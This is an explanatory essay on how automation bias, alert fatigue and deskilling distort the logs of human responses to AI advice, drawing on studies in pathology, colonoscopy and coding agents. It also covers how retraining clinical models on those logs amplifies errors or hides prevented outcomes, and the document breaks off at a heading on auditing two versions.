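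*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured how often wrong advice overturns a correct judgement. The researchers asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI system's estimate on the screen. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for a common type of DNA test.

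The AI system reduced the experts' average error. But in 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the experts moved to the AI system's side of the 25% line, and in 38 of those their original judgement had been correct. The experts therefore changed correct judgements to wrong ones in about 7% of all assisted estimates, close to the 5.2% among Goddard's general practitioners.

This 7% could be too high as a measure of automation bias because the experts never repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 changes may be ordinary variation between two attempts. It could also be too low because the 560 estimates include many where the AI system was right and could not have misled anyone.

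Rosbach and colleagues also estimated how much each source contributed to the final answer. Leaving out a constant, the result was

final estimate = 0.55 × expert's own estimate + 0.44 × AI estimate

If the AI estimate is 20 percentage points too high, the final estimate will therefore be about nine points too high. A log would record this as a modification, and a developer might treat the modified figure as the expert's own opinion, although it contains almost half of the AI's error.

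For half of the images, the experts worked under a ten-second countdown. They gave the AI estimate a weight of 0.48 with the countdown and 0.41 without it. Correct judgements turned into wrong ones equally often in both conditions, but the resulting estimates were off by an average of 28 points with the countdown and 19 without it. Experts who felt more confident while using the AI system tended to rely on it more, so a developer who kept only the confident answers might keep those that relied on the AI most.

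Neither experiment reports how checking changes during a session. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of this with 1,053 paid testers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for the user's permission before each command. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

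If the testers approved every safe command, an early approval multiplied the odds that a command was safe by 1.2 and a late one by 1.05, so even early approvals were weak evidence of safety. However, the testers had less to lose than programmers working on their own projects. Those who reached 50 requests may also have clicked quickly from the start. Anthropic published the figures to explain why an automatic check would replace most permission requests, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly.

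In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex, though careful users would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. A better argument for reflexive approval is that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. Plans give people more to disagree with, but the difference suggests that users do examine some requests. A response to a plan is probably more useful as training data than an approval of one command among dozens.

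### Trust learned over months

Operators also learn from experience how far they can rely on a system. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with around ten sessions did so in 5% of turns, and more experienced people in about 9%. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

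Anthropic concludes that experienced users have changed how they supervise the agent, not necessarily stopped supervising it. New users approve each step in advance, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder, a technology news site, emphasizes that experienced users give the agent more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the data, because the share of turns that users interrupted almost doubled but rose by only four percentage points.

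Many interruptions are not corrections. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users corrected the agent or supplied missing technical context in 32%. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users stopped it because they already had what they needed. If experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons, they correct the agent or give it missing context in about 3% of turns.

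The comparison also involves different groups of people. It covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the following February was a very heavy user. People who distrusted the agent may have left long before then. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, so some of the increase may come from users who always wanted more automation but took a while to change the setting.

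Fewer approvals mean less oversight only if users catch fewer mistakes, and neither rate measures that. If a command deletes files in a second, the user can't interrupt it in time. But when an agent spends 20 minutes on the wrong approach, a user who watches its progress may catch the problem sooner than one who approves each step out of habit. Experienced users probably have less control over single actions and about as much over the general direction of the work.

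It can also make sense for operators to trust a system more and check it less as it improves. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The log still becomes less informative, because operators correct fewer of the remaining errors.

Human feedback is missing most often on complex tasks, where it would be most useful. For agents that developers built on Anthropic's models, some form of human involvement accompanied 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex. A developer who trains on such records should treat an unreviewed action as having no response, because counting it as an acceptance would assume that somebody had reviewed it.

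### Rising overrides and falling trust

Deference can decline over time. In hospitals, the best-known effect of repeated exposure is alert fatigue, in which clinicians who receive many alerts pay less attention to each one and override more of them.

*Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* (Cha, Jung and colleagues, 2020) followed 993 doctors at a large hospital in Seoul for 18 months after it introduced a new records system. The doctors received 2.7 million medication alerts and overrode 61.9% of them. The researchers counted an alert as overridden if the doctor left the prescription as it was. The alerts appeared as a line of text below the prescription, so a doctor could ignore one without clicking anything.

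The override rate began to rise after about a year. On average, a doctor's rate was 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve. It rose more among doctors who received more alerts, which is consistent with alert fatigue, and more among trainees than among senior staff.

Cha and colleagues did not measure whether the overrides were appropriate. The number of alerts also increased after the first year, and the additional alerts may have been less useful. Doctors who had learned which alerts were irrelevant would also override more of them without being less attentive.

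Lack of attention can lead to both alert fatigue and automation bias, though they may look like opposites. They differ in what the software does when the operator does nothing. A coding agent with automatic approval continues, so the log shows something like an acceptance, while the Seoul system left the prescription unchanged, so the log shows an override.

Suppose 40% of a hospital's alerts are right for the patient. Doctors accept 80% of the right alerts they read and none of the wrong ones, and they override every alert they don't read. If they read every alert, they override 68%, and 12% of those overrides are mistakes. If they read only a fifth, they override 94%, and 36% of those overrides are mistakes. In this example, less attention makes an override weaker evidence that the advice was wrong, but an acceptance is still reliable evidence that it was right. Developers therefore need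 to know which response takes no effort before they decide which one to discount.

Trust can also fall when operators see the system make mistakes. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026), a simulation study, describes a sharp loss of trust after a visible error as a robust finding of earlier experiments. Operators may then reject good advice, leaving overrides in the log that reflect an earlier mistake more than the current recommendation.

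A recent experiment found no uniform trend. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 short fictional cases each. Every case came with an AI recommendation, and 11 of the 21 recommendations were deliberately wrong. For each case, participants accepted or rejected the recommendation, rated their trust in it, and then learned whether it was right.

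Trust fell by an average of 0.027 points per case on a seven-point scale, or about half a point from the first case to the last. But it fell in only one of the study's two sets of cases. The sets differed in their cases and in the order of right and wrong advice, and only one had a time limit, so the study can't show which of these differences mattered.

Participants trusted the wrong recommendations 0.77 points less than the correct ones, but they still accepted half of the wrong ones and rejected 16% of the correct ones. As a result, 60% of the recommendations they accepted were correct, compared with 48% of all those they saw. Acceptance was therefore some evidence that a recommendation was correct, but much weaker evidence than a developer would want from a training label.

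Most participants were nurses, whose jobs may not include making these diagnoses, and nobody's health was at stake. Still, the system was wrong more than half the time and participants found out after every case, so they had nearly ideal conditions for learning to distrust it. A clinician at work may wait weeks to discover that a recommendation was wrong, or never find out, so errors will probably do less to limit deference in clinical practice.

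### Loss of skill

Operators who check every recommendation carefully may still become worse at recognising mistakes, which is usually called deskilling. If the operators in the opening example check everything but catch only 60% of errors instead of 80%, acceptance rises from 92% to 94%, and the share of accepted advice that is wrong rises from 2.2% to 4.3%. Deskilling also affects the judgements operators make without advice, which a developer might otherwise use to test the system.

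Most of the evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for growths that could become cancer. AI systems can highlight suspicious areas on the screen. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. Afterwards, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor used AI. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the change with those done without AI in the three months after it.

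The doctors found at least one adenoma, a common type of precancerous growth, in 226 of 795 unassisted examinations before the change (28.4%) and 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%). This is a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience doesn't explain the result.

The patients in the two periods differed in ways that the researchers could only partly adjust for. But one known difference makes the result more convincing, because the later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so detection should have risen slightly. Zhou points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect how much they find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

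Three months is also a short time for doctors with an average of 28 years' experience to lose a skill. They may have searched less actively because they had become used to the software pointing things out. Zhou mentions an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved over less of the screen when they had AI assistance. A change of habit may be easier to reverse than a loss of ability.

A later trial in Norway found no deskilling (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

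| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found that these doctors did about as well after they stopped using the software as before they started, so they had neither learned from it nor become dependent on it. The experienced doctors' results did not change significantly at any point.

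This is stronger evidence than the Polish study in some respects, because Pedersen and colleagues planned the comparison in advance and followed the same doctors over a longer period. But the results for the experienced doctors are consistent with a fall from 28% to about 23%. The software did not help those doctors while they had it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase.

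The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* interprets another colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, as a reassuring sign that doctors keep learning. *Augmentation or erosion?*, which covers clinical AI more widely, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Deskilling is therefore a plausible risk with little evidence so far, whereas several experiments have shown automation bias directly.

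### When an update makes experience misleading

Experienced operators can be very good at knowing when to check a system's advice. A doctor may have learned that the system is reliable for elderly patients but not for younger ones, and save time by checking its advice only for the younger ones. Retraining the system can make what the doctor learned wrong.

Bansal and colleagues give the example of a system that predicts which patients will need to return to hospital. It is right 95% of the time, and a doctor has learned to trust it for elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is right 98% of the time but makes mistakes about the elderly.

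Suppose that among 1,000 patients, the old version makes 50 errors, all on younger people. The doctor checks those cases, catches 40 of the errors and accepts the other 10. The new version makes only 20 errors, but they are all on elderly patients, whose predictions the doctor accepts without checking. Wrong decisions double from 10 to 20, but the logged acceptance rate rises from 96% to 100% because the doctor now accepts every error.

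Bansal and colleagues tested the effect with paid online workers, who had to decide whether objects on a screen were defective. The workers could accept an AI system's answer or use a tool that was always right but paid nothing. Accepting a correct answer earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16. The system was right 80% of the time, and its errors followed a pattern. For example, it might always be wrong about blue squares.

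A worker who has learned the pattern uses the tool for blue squares, accepts everything else and earns an average of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 cents per object. Suppose an update makes the system right 85% of the time but moves all its errors to other objects. If the worker keeps the old rule, the average falls to

0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents

In the experiment, the update came halfway through 150 rounds. Workers whose system became more accurate but made new kinds of error did worse overall than workers whose system never changed, because they had to relearn its pattern of errors. When the update only removed errors, workers' performance improved.

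The researchers then measured how often ordinary retraining causes this problem. Their compatibility score is the share of the old version's correct predictions that the new version also gets right. They trained models to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The scores ranged from 40% to 76%, even though every new model was better overall. Most updates add proportionally less data, so they would probably disrupt less.

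A developer can reduce the disruption by changing what the model minimises during training:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old version got right

If λ is 1, a mistake on a case the old version got right counts twice. Bansal and colleagues found that they could make updates somewhat more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but that high compatibility could require a noticeably less accurate model. The method also requires knowing which old answers were right. If the developer uses acceptances to decide this, the penalty will also apply when the new version corrects an error that operators failed to notice.

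When a developer updates a system often, as Cursor does with Composer, operators have little time to learn how reliable each version is, although each probably differs only slightly from the last. Clinicians using a hospital system that changes monthly have more time, but they see far fewer cases and rarely learn the outcomes quickly. In both settings, decisions to accept or override soon after an update may reflect what people believed about the previous version, so developers should record which version produced each recommendation.

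### Interface measures and their costs

One way to limit deference is to have operators record their own decision before they see the advice. The log then contains a judgement that the advice did not influence, so the developer can count how often the advice led someone from a right answer to a wrong one. Biswas cites research in which people used AI differently when they were made to think before accepting its advice.

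Deciding before seeing the advice doesn't remove automation bias. In Goddard's study, general practitioners first prescribed unaided, and the advice still misled some of them. The main benefit in that study, as in Noti and Chen's experiment, was a record of what each person thought before seeing the advice.

Asking operators to decide before they see the advice takes up time that the advice would otherwise save. Suppose a clinician receives 30 recommendations a day and needs two minutes to decide each case unaided. Deciding first would add an hour to the day if done in every case, but only six minutes if done in a random tenth of them, which would still provide three independent judgements a day. Clinicians may put less effort into a first answer if they know that advice will follow, so the developer should compare some of these answers with ones given when no advice was coming.

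Occasional unaided work might also help operators keep their skills. The Polish study gives some reason for doubt, because its doctors still performed many colonoscopies without AI and their detection rate apparently fell anyway.

Levy and colleagues suggest that one person annotate the text without suggestions and a second person then add anything the software found that the first missed. This should prevent the loss of initiative they saw in their study, but they have not tested it, and it requires two people. They also propose having the software mark phrases without choosing an entry, so that the annotator has to think about each one. Another proposal is to occasionally plant a wrong suggestion to alert people who accept it.

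Simply telling people when to be careful may achieve little. Levy and colleagues gave some clinicians a flag showing whether the software had high or low confidence in each entry. The flags were informative: 90% of high-confidence entries were right, compared with 70% of low-confidence ones. But they made no noticeable difference to how often clinicians corrected wrong entries, and some clinicians said they paid little attention to the flags. A more prominent warning might work better, but it would also add to the interruptions that cause alert fatigue.

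Making fewer decisions takes less effort from the operator. A coding agent could request approval for its plan and for irreversible actions, and carry out routine commands without asking. People could then give each request more attention, and their answers would probably be more informative. However, when Noti and Chen's participants saw less advice, they were more likely to follow it exactly, so an operator who sees only a few carefully chosen recommendations may come to assume that they are all correct.

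## What happens when the system is retrained on decisions it influenced

When an operator accepts a wrong recommendation, the mistake can enter the next training set as a correct answer. The next version then makes more mistakes of the same kind, operators accept some of those too, and the data get worse with each update. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) call this error amplification in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*. Good advice can also distort the data. If a warning leads a doctor to save a patient, the record shows only that the patient recovered, and the warning looks like a false alarm.

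### How a false alarm becomes a label

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, give the example of a model that predicts which intensive care patients will die. If it wrongly predicts a death and the doctors believe it, they may stop trying to cure the patient and only relieve symptoms. The patient then dies, which seems to confirm the prediction. In both papers, the researchers simulate this with a simple rule for the recorded label:

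- A patient who would have died anyway gets a positive label.
- A patient who would have lived gets a positive label if the model predicted death and the clinicians followed the prediction, which happens with probability *p*.
- Everyone else gets a negative label.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die anyway, and the model has a false positive rate of 20%, so it raises a false alarm for 180 of the other 900. If clinicians follow every alarm, all 180 are labeled positive, so 180 of the 280 positive labels (64%) are wrong. If they follow half of the false alarms, 90 of the 190 positive labels (47%) are wrong.

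The damage grows when the developer resets the model's cut-off, the score above which it raises an alarm. Suppose the developer wants a false positive rate of 20%, measures it on the newest records, and finds that the model still ranks patients in the same order. With full trust, all 180 false alarms now look correct, so the model seems to have made no false alarms among the 720 recorded survivors. The developer lowers the cut-off until the model flags 20% of them, which adds 144 patients. The true false positive rate is now 324 out of 900, or 36%. In general,

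next true rate = target + (1 − target) × *p* × current true rate

| Version | Target 20%, full trust | Target 20%, half trust | Target 10%, full trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Second | 36% | 28% | 19% |
| Third | 49% | 31% | 27% |
| Fourth | 59% | 32% | 34% |
| Long run | 100% | 33% | 100% |

The developer sees a rate exactly on target every time. The true rate levels off with half trust, because clinicians keep overriding half of the false alarms and those patients stay in the records as survivors.

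The last two columns both start with 90 false labels per 1,000 patients, but the damage continues only with full trust. Adam and colleagues found a similar contrast in their 2022 simulations. Performance fell less when people kept a random half of the false alarms from becoming labels than when a stricter cut-off halved the false alarms. Random corrections probably help more because they leave some correct labels among the patients the model misjudges most badly.

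### The intensive care simulations

For the 2020 paper, Adam and colleagues applied the label rule to records of 31,269 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital between 1996 and 2019. About 10% of the patients died. The researchers set each model's false positive rate to 20% at the start and reset the cut-off after every update, using the original training data as well as the new records.

In one test, researchers shuffled the records and updated a logistic regression model, which adds up weighted risk factors, about 50 times. Its false positive rate kept rising while its AUC stayed stable. AUC measures only how well the scores rank patients who died above survivors, so it can stay the same even as the model raises alarms for more survivors.

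However, the AUC doesn't always stay stable when errors are amplified. When the researchers kept the records in date order and used a random forest, which combines many decision trees, the AUC fell too. The updated model did worse than one trained on the records up to 1997 and never updated, but it did better without the false labels. A hospital's model therefore loses accuracy as patients and treatments change if it is never retrained, but retraining it on labels it has corrupted can be worse.

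How quickly the false positive rate rose depended heavily on the data used for each update. It rose fastest when the researchers adjusted the model using only the latest batch, and retraining on only the past year's data was also among the worst methods. It rose most slowly when they kept all earlier records, including those from before the model came into use. This conflicts with an earlier study of patients from the same hospital, which recommended retraining on the past year's data because that method adapted fastest to a new records system.

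The model's false positive rate rose more slowly when clinicians trusted the model less. The researchers compared clinicians who followed every prediction with clinicians who followed between 50% and 90% of them and otherwise used their own judgement. The clinicians' own false positive rate, which the researchers varied from 1% to 20%, had much less effect on this increase.

In another version, trust adapted to the model's performance:

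trust = 1 − the model's latest false positive rate

This slowed the rise for XGBoost but not for the random forest. The researchers calculated the false positive rate from the original training data, whose labels the model had never influenced. Clinicians on a ward wouldn't have that rate. Every false alarm they had followed would appear to have been right, so their trust might rise as the model got worse. Even the original data were misleading for the random forest, because its cut-off rose over time. This reduced false alarms among the original patients and so increased trust, although the model was doing worse on new patients.

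Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, object that such work assumes unrealistic neglect by physicians and rigid adherence to wrong predictions. The criticism is fair when the label is death, since few false alarms would cause one. The rule is more plausible when the label is itself a human judgement, such as a diagnosis in the chart or an acceptance in the log. In that case, *p* is the share of wrong advice that operators accept, which was about half in the experiment by Choudhury and colleagues.

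### When correct advice looks wrong

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the opposite problem with a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Clinicians respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure holds. The warning was correct, but the record contains no event after it.

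| | Clinicians follow a false alarm | Clinicians follow a correct warning |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome without the warning | Patient recovers | Patient gets worse |
| Recorded outcome | Patient gets worse | Patient recovers |
| The warning appears to be | Right | Wrong |
| Effect of retraining | More warnings for similar patients | Fewer warnings for similar patients |

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a drug that raises the risk of an emergency hospital admission. A risk score identifies the danger, doctors take patients off the drug, and admissions fall. If the developer then trains a new score on who was taking the drug at the start and who was later admitted, the drug looks safer than it is. Doctors who use the new score may leave patients on the drug.

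To measure the effect, Vaid and colleagues divided intensive care records into ten periods and retrained a model after each one, always setting it to catch 90% of deaths. In one version, they assumed that 5% of correct warnings prevented a death. After one retraining, the AUC was 0.74, compared with 0.82 for a model whose predictions had not influenced the records. Specificity, the share of survivors for whom the model raises no alarm, was 0.27 instead of 0.44, which means 730 false alarms per 1,000 survivors instead of 560. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time in clinical settings* (2023), one retraining reduced specificity by 9% to 39% in the published version of the study.

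Prevented deaths may not explain most of this loss. To represent neglect, the simulation also changed the outcome to death for 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly rated as safe. If 10% of patients die and 5% of correct warnings prevent a death, the warnings prevent four or five deaths per 1,000 patients, while the neglect rule adds about four. Averaged over all the retrainings, specificity fell from 0.60 to 0.48 when 5% of correct warnings prevented a death, and to 0.41 when 50% did. The tenfold increase lowered specificity by only a further 0.07, compared with the initial drop of 0.12, which suggests that neglect or some other fixed part of the simulation had a large effect.

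The same study shows that one model can distort the training data for another. Some deaths in intensive care follow kidney injury, so a model that helps doctors prevent kidney injury also prevents some deaths. In a simulation where half of the kidney model's correct warnings succeeded, the records no longer included 185 of the 404 deaths linked to kidney injury. A new model trained on these records to predict death had a specificity of 0.54 instead of 0.63. This problem can occur even when the two models come from different developers.

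When a diagnostic model's labels come from the diagnoses doctors enter after seeing its advice, the advice can change those labels. Vaid and colleagues argue that treatment can't alter the labels of diagnostic models because it can't change what a patient already had, but this holds only if the labels reflect the disease itself.

### Mistaking success for failure

Prevented outcomes can also lead a developer to retrain a model that works well. Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 patients would die without treatment. The system correctly flags 90 of them and raises 180 false alarms, and treatment saves 30 of the 90. The records now contain 60 deaths among the 270 flagged patients and 10 among the rest, so only 22% of the alarms appear to be correct, when 33% were.

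Ansari, Baur and Admon simulated a model whose true accuracy stayed constant (*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, 2026). When its alerts raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, the measured share of alerts that were correct fell about 65% below its true value, and the measured share of adverse outcomes that the model caught fell about 40% below its true value. Liley and colleagues prove that, for similar reasons, an improved model can score worse than the one it replaces, so managers might reject a useful update.

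Ansari and colleagues propose adding the prevented outcomes back:

true share of correct alarms = (recorded deaths among flagged patients + prevented deaths) / alarms

In the example, this is (60 + 30) / 270 = 33%. The developer estimates the number of prevented deaths by multiplying the number of additional patients treated by the reduction in their risk of death. If 100 more patients received treatment and it lowered their risk by 30 percentage points, it prevented 30 deaths.

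The correction worked well in simulations, but its accuracy depends on the accuracy of the estimated treatment effect. If the treatment had lowered the risk by 15 points, the corrected figure would be 28%. An estimate from ordinary records will be wrong if clinicians had unrecorded reasons for treating some patients and not others. The method also assumes that the system influences clinicians only through its alerts, so it wouldn't work if they could see the risk scores of patients without an alert.

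### Evidence from CHARTwatch

Most of the evidence on retraining comes from simulations in which researchers choose how often advice changes an outcome. A team in Toronto tried to measure how often this happens with CHARTwatch, a system that predicts which patients on medical wards will deteriorate. St. Michael's Hospital introduced it in October 2020. According to *From compute to care*, the software runs every hour and sends high-risk alerts to doctors' phones.

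For their 2025 poster *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues surveyed clinicians about each of 100 consecutive alerts and reviewed the patients' charts. Clinicians had already expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with another 30 and disagreed with 34. Their agreement was associated with what they did next, such as ordering tests or starting treatment.

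The team then simulated retraining under different assumptions about how often an alert prevents the outcome. In the scenario closest to CHARTwatch, alerts prevented it 10% of the time. For CHARTwatch, they estimate that each retraining would lower the AUC by less than 2%, but the losses would add up, so five retrainings could lower it by almost 10% in the worst case.

This effect is much milder than the one Vaid and colleagues found. They assumed half that success rate, and their model lost almost 10% of its AUC after one retraining. The patients and models differ, but the contrast is another reason to suspect that neglect caused much of the loss in their simulation.

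The CHARTwatch estimate is also uncertain. Even if all 100 alerts counted towards it, a rate of 10% would be consistent with a true rate between about 5% and 18%. The estimate also depends on someone's judgment of what would have happened to each patient without the alert, which a chart can't show. The team seems to have published the results only as a poster, which leaves out many details of the method.

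### Where repeated retraining leads

Researchers call a prediction performative if making it changes the outcome. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give the example of a bank that charges an applicant a high interest rate because its model predicts a default. The higher payments may cause the default. A model's performative risk is its average error on the data that arise while that model is in use. The usual measure of error assumes the data would be the same whichever model the developer released.

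A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it helped produce gives the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has lower performative risk. Retraining can reach a stable model that isn't optimal, and even an accurate model can lead to bad outcomes.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses a simple case in which the average outcome depends partly on the prediction:

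average outcome = signal + β × current prediction

The signal is the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model, and β measures the model's influence. If the developer retrains on enough data, the next prediction equals the average outcome. Suppose 40% of a group of patients would die if no model were in use, and the first model correctly predicts this.

| β | Successive predictions | Long run |
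|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (warnings prevent deaths) | 40%, 20%, 30%, 25% | 26.7% |
| −1 (warnings prevent more deaths) | 40%, 0%, 40%, 0% | Never settles |
| 0.5 (predictions cause deaths) | 40%, 60%, 70%, 75% | 80% |

In the first row, retraining makes the predictions more accurate but leaves patients worse off. The first model predicted a risk of 40%, and clinicians treated patients enough to cut the actual risk to 20%. In the long run, the model predicts 26.7%, so clinicians treat less intensively, and 26.7% of patients die. If the treatment is scarce or has serious side effects, treating less might be a sensible compromise, but nobody has weighed those factors.

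The second row shows an oscillation that Liley and colleagues prove can occur when clinicians react strongly enough to a score. They compare it to flu vaccination. A high predicted risk leads to widespread vaccination, so the next model is trained on data with little flu and predicts a low risk, and people might then stop vaccinating.

The third row is a self-fulfilling prophecy. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model gives patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance, so they aren't offered ECMO and they die. The retrained model gives similar patients a 0% chance. The original 9% may have been accurate, but if ECMO later improved, the hospital couldn't find out, because it would have no treated patients of this kind.

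Hardt offers a more hopeful result. Ordinary retraining settles down only if β is between −1 and 1, but the developer can add a penalty on large predictions, δ:

next prediction = (signal + β × current prediction) / (1 + δ)

With a large enough penalty, the predictions converge even if the model's influence is very strong. If β is the same for every case, the predictions end up proportional to the signal, so they rank the cases correctly.

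The ranking can be wrong if the model influences some cases more than others. Suppose a platform predicts how long people will watch two videos and promotes those with high predictions. A useful video would get 4 minutes on its own merits and has a β of 0.2, while a sensational one would get 2 minutes and has a β of 0.8. Without a penalty, the predictions settle at 5 minutes for the useful video and 10 for the sensational one. A penalty of 1 lowers them to 2.2 and 1.7, which restores the right order, but a penalty below 0.4 would leave the sensational video ahead. The penalised predictions are also far below the real viewing times, which may not matter for ranking videos but would be dangerous in a score that doctors use as a probability.

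The developer can also estimate β from two retrainings. In the third row of the table, the prediction rises by 20 points and then by 10, so β is 10/20, or 0.5. The signal is then 60% − 0.5 × 40% = 40%. This works only if the signal and β stay the same between updates and there is enough data to distinguish the changes from noise.

A stable signal can be wrong. In a system trained on acceptances, the stable signal includes every reason for acceptance that doesn't depend on the current model, such as clinicians' preference for familiar doses. Retraining could therefore converge reliably on the clinic's usual dose, even if that dose is wrong for many patients.

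### Remedies in retraining

The main remedies differ in how well they deal with the two problems.

| Remedy | Error amplification | Prevented outcomes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the cases that the system flagged | Large improvement | Partial improvement | Loses many of the sickest patients |
| Allow fewer false alarms | Slower damage | Unclear | Misses more patients |
| Use a simpler model | Slower damage when false alarms are common | A simpler model did worse | Can be less accurate on clean data |
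| Update less often | Helps if the developer discards old data | Unclear | Adapts more slowly |
| Predict the outcome under each treatment | Unclear | Removes the bias if the assumptions hold | Requires knowing why patients got each treatment |

In their 2020 simulations, Adam and colleagues came closest to the ideal result when they dropped every new patient the model had flagged. Dropping a random selection of patients with positive labels worked nearly as well, but dropping only those the model was least confident about worked worse. In the example with 270 flagged patients, dropping them all would leave 730 patients and only 10 deaths, all of which the model had missed. The developer therefore needs to keep the records from before the system was in use, as the researchers did.

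Vaid and colleagues found that dropping patients corrected only part of the loss from prevented outcomes. Colacci and colleagues suggest dropping only the flagged patients who didn't deteriorate, since the alert may have saved them. In the example, this would remove the 30 patients whom treatment saved, but also all 180 false alarms. The only flagged patients left in the new data would be those who died, so the model couldn't learn from those data which of its alarms were false. Correcting for error amplification would instead mean dropping the flagged patients who died, because those are the suspect cases. A developer who faces both problems has little choice but to drop all the flagged cases.

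**Allowing fewer false alarms.** Developers often choose the cut-off that gives the best results at release. Adam and colleagues found that choosing it by F1 score, a popular measure, led to a false positive rate of 19% on the intensive care data. They suggest instead choosing, from the cut-offs clinicians would accept, the one with the fewest false alarms. This gave a rate of 9% and better average performance in the years after 2002. With enough data, developers can also simulate several updates for each cut-off and compare the results.

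Using a simpler model can slow the deterioration caused by retraining, because a large neural network can memorise false labels that a simpler model would treat as noise. Adam and colleagues found that a four-layer network deteriorated much faster than logistic regression when the initial false positive rate was 20%. At 10%, model size made no clear difference. Standard methods of limiting what a large network can memorise also helped. But simpler models don't always do better. In the simulations of prevented outcomes, Vaid and colleagues got better results from the more complex of their two models.

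**Updating less often.** Adam and colleagues compared updates after every 500, 1,000 and 2,500 new cases. When they kept all the old data, the frequency made no significant difference. When they used a sliding window, which drops the oldest cases as new ones arrive, frequent updates did more damage. Cursor updates Composer on a five-hour cycle and also relies almost entirely on fresh data. The sliding-window result may not apply to Composer because its training method is different, but it is a reason to keep some older, trusted examples for comparison.

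Balcarcel and colleagues favour models that predict what would happen to a patient under each possible treatment. Such a model could learn that a patient is at high risk without fluids and low risk with them, so a recovery after treatment wouldn't count as evidence that the warning was wrong. Adding the treatment as an input isn't enough. Ansari and colleagues point out that sicker patients get more treatment, so the model may learn that treatment is a sign of danger.

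Developers can also look for signs that a feedback loop has begun. Adam and colleagues propose testing whether the share of recorded deaths that the model predicted rises suddenly after release, as it would if false alarms were becoming labels. For a model trained on 1,000 patients with a false positive rate of 20%, the test detected the problem after 20 new patients, before the false positive rate had risen. For a model trained on 100 patients, detection took 30 new patients, and the false positive rate had reached 46% by then. Prevented deaths lower the same share, so a system with both problems might pass the test.

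Most of these remedies work better if the developer knows which outcomes the advice influenced. Vaid and colleagues urge hospitals to record when clinicians act on a prediction, and an advisory system's interaction log already does this. An acceptance is weak evidence that the advice was right, but it is a useful sign that the advice may have changed the outcome. This sign will sometimes mislead, because clinicians who already expected a CHARTwatch alert might have acted without it. Advice can also influence a decision that overrides it, as the modified estimates in the study by Rosbach and colleagues showed.

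## Checking the system with evidence that does not depend on acceptance

Suppose clinicians accept 80% of the advice from the current version of a hospital's advisory system and 88% from a new version. The new version may be better, its advice may be more familiar, or the clinicians may have stopped checking it. To find out, the developer needs independent labels. An independent label is either a judgement of the right answer by someone who has not seen the system's advice, or a later outcome that the advice did not affect.

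### An audit of two versions

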